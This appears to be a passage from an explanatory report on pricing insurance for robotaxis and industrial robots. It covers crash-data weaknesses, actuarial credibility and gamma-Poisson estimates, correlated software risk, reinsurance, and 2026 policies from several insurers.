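NHTSA collects these reports under its 2021 Standing General Order, mainly to find defects, and they are hard to use for calculating crash rates. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, so the data include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot and others hit by a parking gate's arm. Human drivers, by contrast, fail to report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

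In April 2026, IIHS (2026) sent NHTSA a list of faults and proposed corrections. The table gives the ones that matter most for pricing.

| Fault | Why it matters to an insurer | What IIHS proposed |
|---|---|---|
| No mileage | Nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage | Monthly mileage by location |
| Several records for one crash (1,692 records described 977 incidents) | A simple count is far too high | One up-to-date record per crash |
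| Vague descriptions, such as "minor damage" | The phrase can mean a scratched bumper or a broken rear window | Standard codes for types of damage |
| Companies can black out the whole description | An outsider cannot judge severity or blame | A ban on complete redaction |
| The reports cover automation that was on within 30 seconds of the crash | A human may have been driving at the moment of impact | The automation level in use immediately before impact |
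| One code for remote driving and remote advice | A remote worker's mistake may look like a software failure | Separate codes with clear definitions |

Mileage is the most important omission. The same study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. An insurer can ask a company for its mileage before offering a quote but cannot compare that company with competitors that keep theirs private.

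### Newer crashes and other operators

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 Waymo crashes in the same four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. This rate is not directly comparable with 1.28 because it includes minor crashes that IIHS would have excluded. The closest earlier figure is 7.4 per million miles, based on the 372 crashes of any severity that the IIHS study counted for Waymo's driverless cars. The fall from 7.4 to 5.6 does not prove that the taxis improved, because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025.

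Jang's city crash rates range from 2.9 in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. These rates are also uncertain, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. Waymo reached Austin late, so the city probably had a larger share of recent miles than of total miles, which would make its true crash rate lower than 10.2.

One developer's crash rate is a poor guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and reported 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later one. Cruise drove less than a million miles in total, and the counts include minor contacts, but the difference is fourfold, large enough that an insurer pricing Cruise on Waymo's record would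 have charged far too little.

### How much weight to give 26 claims

Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, call the weight they give to a group's own record its credibility. One traditional method gives a record full weight only if it is large enough for the number of claims to fall within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time. This requires (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 expected claims. For a smaller record, the weight is the square root of the share of that standard it reaches. The 26 claims expected in the Swiss Re study give

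*Z* = √(26 / 1,082) ≈ 0.16

The insurer applies this weight to the 92% reduction and discounts the expected cost of claims by about 14%. For a fleet of 4,000 taxis with an expected cost of $3,000 each, that lowers the total from $12 million to about $10.3 million.

At the human rate, Waymo would need about a billion miles to reach 1,082 expected claims, and the hypothetical fleet would need more than five years. If the insurer based the weight on actual claims, Waymo's two would get only 0.04, and the safer of two fleets with the same mileage would get less weight. The standard also covers only the number of claims. The cost of a claim varies enormously, so an equally reliable estimate of the total cost requires many more claims.

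A gamma-Poisson estimate starts from a different place. The insurer first states how much it thinks the true claim rates of different fleets vary around the human average. The gamma distribution describes that belief, and the Poisson distribution describes how the number of claims varies by chance. If *c* is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and *a* = 1/*c*², the estimated rate, as a share of the human one, is

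(*a* + actual claims) / (*a* + expected claims)

If the insurer thinks fleets typically differ by 50%, *a* is 4 and the estimate is (4 + 2) / (4 + 26) = 0.20. The discount is then 80%, and the fleet's expected cost falls to $2.4 million. The table shows how the answer depends on the starting belief.

| How much fleets differ (*c*) | Estimated rate, compared with humans | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 19% |
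| 25% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 11% | 89% |

Under the traditional method, the insurer relies on the record only if it is large enough to be precise, and otherwise falls back on the human average, however surprising the record is. To get a 14% discount from the gamma-Poisson formula, the insurer would have to believe that fleets typically differ from human drivers by only about 8%, which is very hard to believe given the gap between Waymo and Cruise. If Waymo's true rate had been only 14% below the human one, the chance of two or fewer claims would have been about one in 18 million.

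The 80% discount is therefore a much better estimate for the miles in the study. But an insurer covers next year's miles, which will involve new software and perhaps new cities, so it has a reason to offer a smaller discount. An insurer that believes fleets differ widely will also charge a developer with no record for the uncertainty, because its taxis might be much safer than human drivers or, like Cruise's, considerably worse.

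Jang estimates how much weight to give each city's own record by measuring how much crash rates differ between cities. The weights run from 0.12 for Austin to 0.46 for Phoenix, and a city would need about 56 million miles for its record to count for half. The forecasts for cities without driverless taxis are extremely uncertain. The 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, too wide to set a useful price. Jang also proposes relying most on data from cities with similar streets, but calculates that data from about a dozen cities would be needed to show that this improves the forecasts.

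Factories have even fewer claims. The Ohio study found 1,076 robot-related claims in 20 years across all state-insured employers, which is roughly the number that the traditional method requires. A factory that expects one such claim every ten years would be given a weight of about 1% for a year without an accident.

### Whether the data are still too thin

The insurance industry accepts that Waymo's results are good but doubts that the evidence is sufficient for much larger fleets. IIHS reports that its president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the present data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. APCIA, the insurers' trade association, told state legislators that its members need to know which driving systems and software a vehicle carries. It wants owners to be able to release their data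 for pricing and claims, and it wants insurers to be free to refuse cover.

Waymo said the IIHS study confirmed the company's own peer-reviewed analyses, Streetsblog USA reports. Waymo's joint study with Swiss Re used insurance claims, while IIHS used crash reports. These sources have different weaknesses, but both studies found that the cars crash less. Waymo's cars passed 200 million miles in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the Swiss Re study.

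Waymo has the stronger case on whether its cars had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers in those cities. The insurers are right about severe injuries, new cities and other developers, which greatly affect the price of insurance. Part of the disagreement would disappear if every company published its mileage. APCIA's members would gain commercially from easier access to the data, but that does not make the request unreasonable.

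Another objection is that average human driving is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers do. The objection matters more to a court than to an insurer, which needs to know whether the taxis will cost it more or less than the drivers it already covers.

### When one update causes many claims

Suppose the 4,000 taxis have half the human claim rate, so the insurer expects about 100 injury claims in a year. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, and the insurer can be fairly confident that there will be fewer than 120 claims.

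But every taxi runs the same software. Suppose this year's versions could turn out better or worse than expected, shifting the whole fleet's claim rate with a coefficient of variation of 50%. With 100 claims expected, the variance is then 100 + (0.5 × 100)² = 2,600 and the standard deviation is about 51, so almost 200 claims in a year would no longer be remarkable.

Insurers usually deal with uncertainty by covering more people, because unexpectedly high and low claims tend to cancel out. Covering more vehicles does not reduce the uncertainty from a fault that they all share.

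| Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 51 (51%) |
| 1,000 | 32 (3%) | 501 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 5,001 (50%) |

If the insurer charges a fifth of the standard deviation for uncertainty and each claim costs $60,000, the fleet with 100 expected claims pays an uncertainty charge of $120,000 without the shared factor and about $610,000 with it. A developer could lower this charge by releasing each update in stages. But the 50% is an assumption, and insurers have too few years of robotaxi claims to measure it.

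Robot makers could face the same problem. The same controller software may run robot arms in thousands of factories, and one learned model may control a whole range of humanoids.

### Limits and reinsurance

An insurer can limit its exposure through the policy's terms. Suppose a faulty update causes 60 injuries over three weeks, each costing $100,000. A limit of $1 million per accident does not help because every accident falls below it, so the insurer pays $6 million. If the policy also has a limit of $4 million for all accidents from the same software fault, the operator must pay the other $2 million. This second limit shifts part of the loss to the operator without reducing the total, and if the operator is a small company, some of the injured people may go unpaid. In Britain, a motor insurer could not use such a clause against the victims.

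The insurer can also buy reinsurance. Suppose its reinsurer agrees to pay whatever a single event costs above $2 million, up to a further $10 million. If the faulty update counts as one event under the contract, the reinsurer pays $4 million of the $6 million. If each collision counts as a separate event, none reaches $2 million and the reinsurer pays nothing. A reinsurance contract written for storms may group losses into one event only if they occur within a few days of each other, while a software fault can go unnoticed for weeks. The insurer and reinsurer should therefore agree in advance how to treat a series of accidents with one software cause, and what evidence would prove that cause.

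Reinsurers also face an accumulation problem. If one reinsurer covers several insurers whose customers all use the same driving software, the losses from a fault in that software combine in the reinsurer's accounts.

### Repricing after an update

Insurers who set an annual premium assume that the risk stays roughly the same during the year. Jang instead treats each software release as a sudden change in what the insurer is covering. One way to allow for this is to give old experience less weight after an update.

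In the gamma-Poisson example, the starting belief and the Swiss Re results gave an estimate of 6 / 30, or 20% of the human rate. If the insurer halves the weight of that evidence after a new release, the fraction becomes 3 / 15. The estimate is still 20%, but new claims will change it faster. In the next four weeks the 4,000 taxis drive about 15 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about 15 injury claims. If the taxis cause eight, the new estimate is (3 + 8) / (15 + 15), or about 37%, and the expected annual cost rises from $2.4 million to about $4.4 million. With the old evidence at full weight, the estimate would be 31%.

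Injured people rarely make their claims within four weeks, so the insurer would have to rely on crash notifications and sensor data from the operator. The insurer also needs to know exactly which software was running. The 648 crash reports that Jang used contain only three distinct version names for a period of almost a year. That period included the release that caused Waymo's taxis to pass stopped school buses and the update meant to fix it, and the names may be too broad to tell the two apart.

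### Policies on sale in 2026

The American digital insurer Lemonade halves its price per mile when a Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature is on. Despite its name, the feature is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it. Lemonade launched the policy in Arizona in January, and *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) reported its expansion to Colorado in June. In October, Lemonade extended the policy to some Teslas with older computers (Lemonade, 2026).

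The discount halves the per-mile rate while the feature is on, but not the base charge for a parked car. If the base charge were $40 a month and the normal rate were 6 cents a mile, someone who drove 1,000 miles a month, 600 of them with the feature on, would pay $82 instead of $100.

Lemonade bases the discount on Tesla's own data. According to Lemonade, these show 52% fewer crashes with the feature on, but the reduction is only 14% on highways, compared with 63% elsewhere. A driver who uses it only on highways therefore gets a 50% discount for a much smaller reduction in risk. The comparison may also overstate the software's safety benefit, since drivers can switch it on for easy journeys and take over when the road becomes difficult. Tesla's data cover far more miles than the Swiss Re study, so the main doubt about them is bias, which more miles of the same kind would not remove.

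Lemonade's policy comes close to pricing risk by software update. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Lemonade's models use the installed software version to predict risk, and that the company expects to cut its rates further as Tesla releases updates. It is less clear how quickly Lemonade would raise rates after an update that made the cars less safe.

Allianz Partners will supply Waymo with both fleet and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Having one insurer for both should prevent some disputes over which policy applies.

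PYMNTS also reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to start selling cover for AI robots in November 2026, at about 20% more than conventional industrial cover. The policy pays for repairs, injuries to other people and damage to their property, as well as the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot. Some of the higher price may pay for the additional benefits, so it does not necessarily mean that Tokio Marine considers AI robots 20% more dangerous.

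The Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. This suits a company that hires a robot for a two-day exhibition, but the number of days is a crude measure of risk, because a robot that spends a day among visitors can hurt far more people than one that spends a month in a locked warehouse.

### Credit for a certificate or a safety case

Lemonade's published conditions for its discount cover the car's computer, its software version and the miles driven with the feature on. They do not include a safety certificate or a safety case. Insurers often negotiate fleet policies privately, so an underwriter may consider these documents without publishing a discount for them.

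A certificate or safety case would be most useful to an insurer before claims accumulate. Suppose an underwriter finds a new fleet's safety case convincing and lowers its starting estimate from the human rate to 70% of that rate. The fleet gets a 30% discount before it has driven a mile. If it then has the same record as Waymo in the Swiss Re study, the estimate falls to 19% of the human rate, compared with 20% without the safety case, so by that stage the safety case has almost no effect on the price.

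A factory may have too few claims ever to reach that stage. Evidence that the integrator tested the gate and measured the robot arm's stopping time could therefore affect its premium for as long as the robot cell stays unchanged. To base the size of the discount on experience, the insurer would need to compare accidents at factories with and without such evidence. Insurers would have to pool their claims and record how each robot cell was tested.
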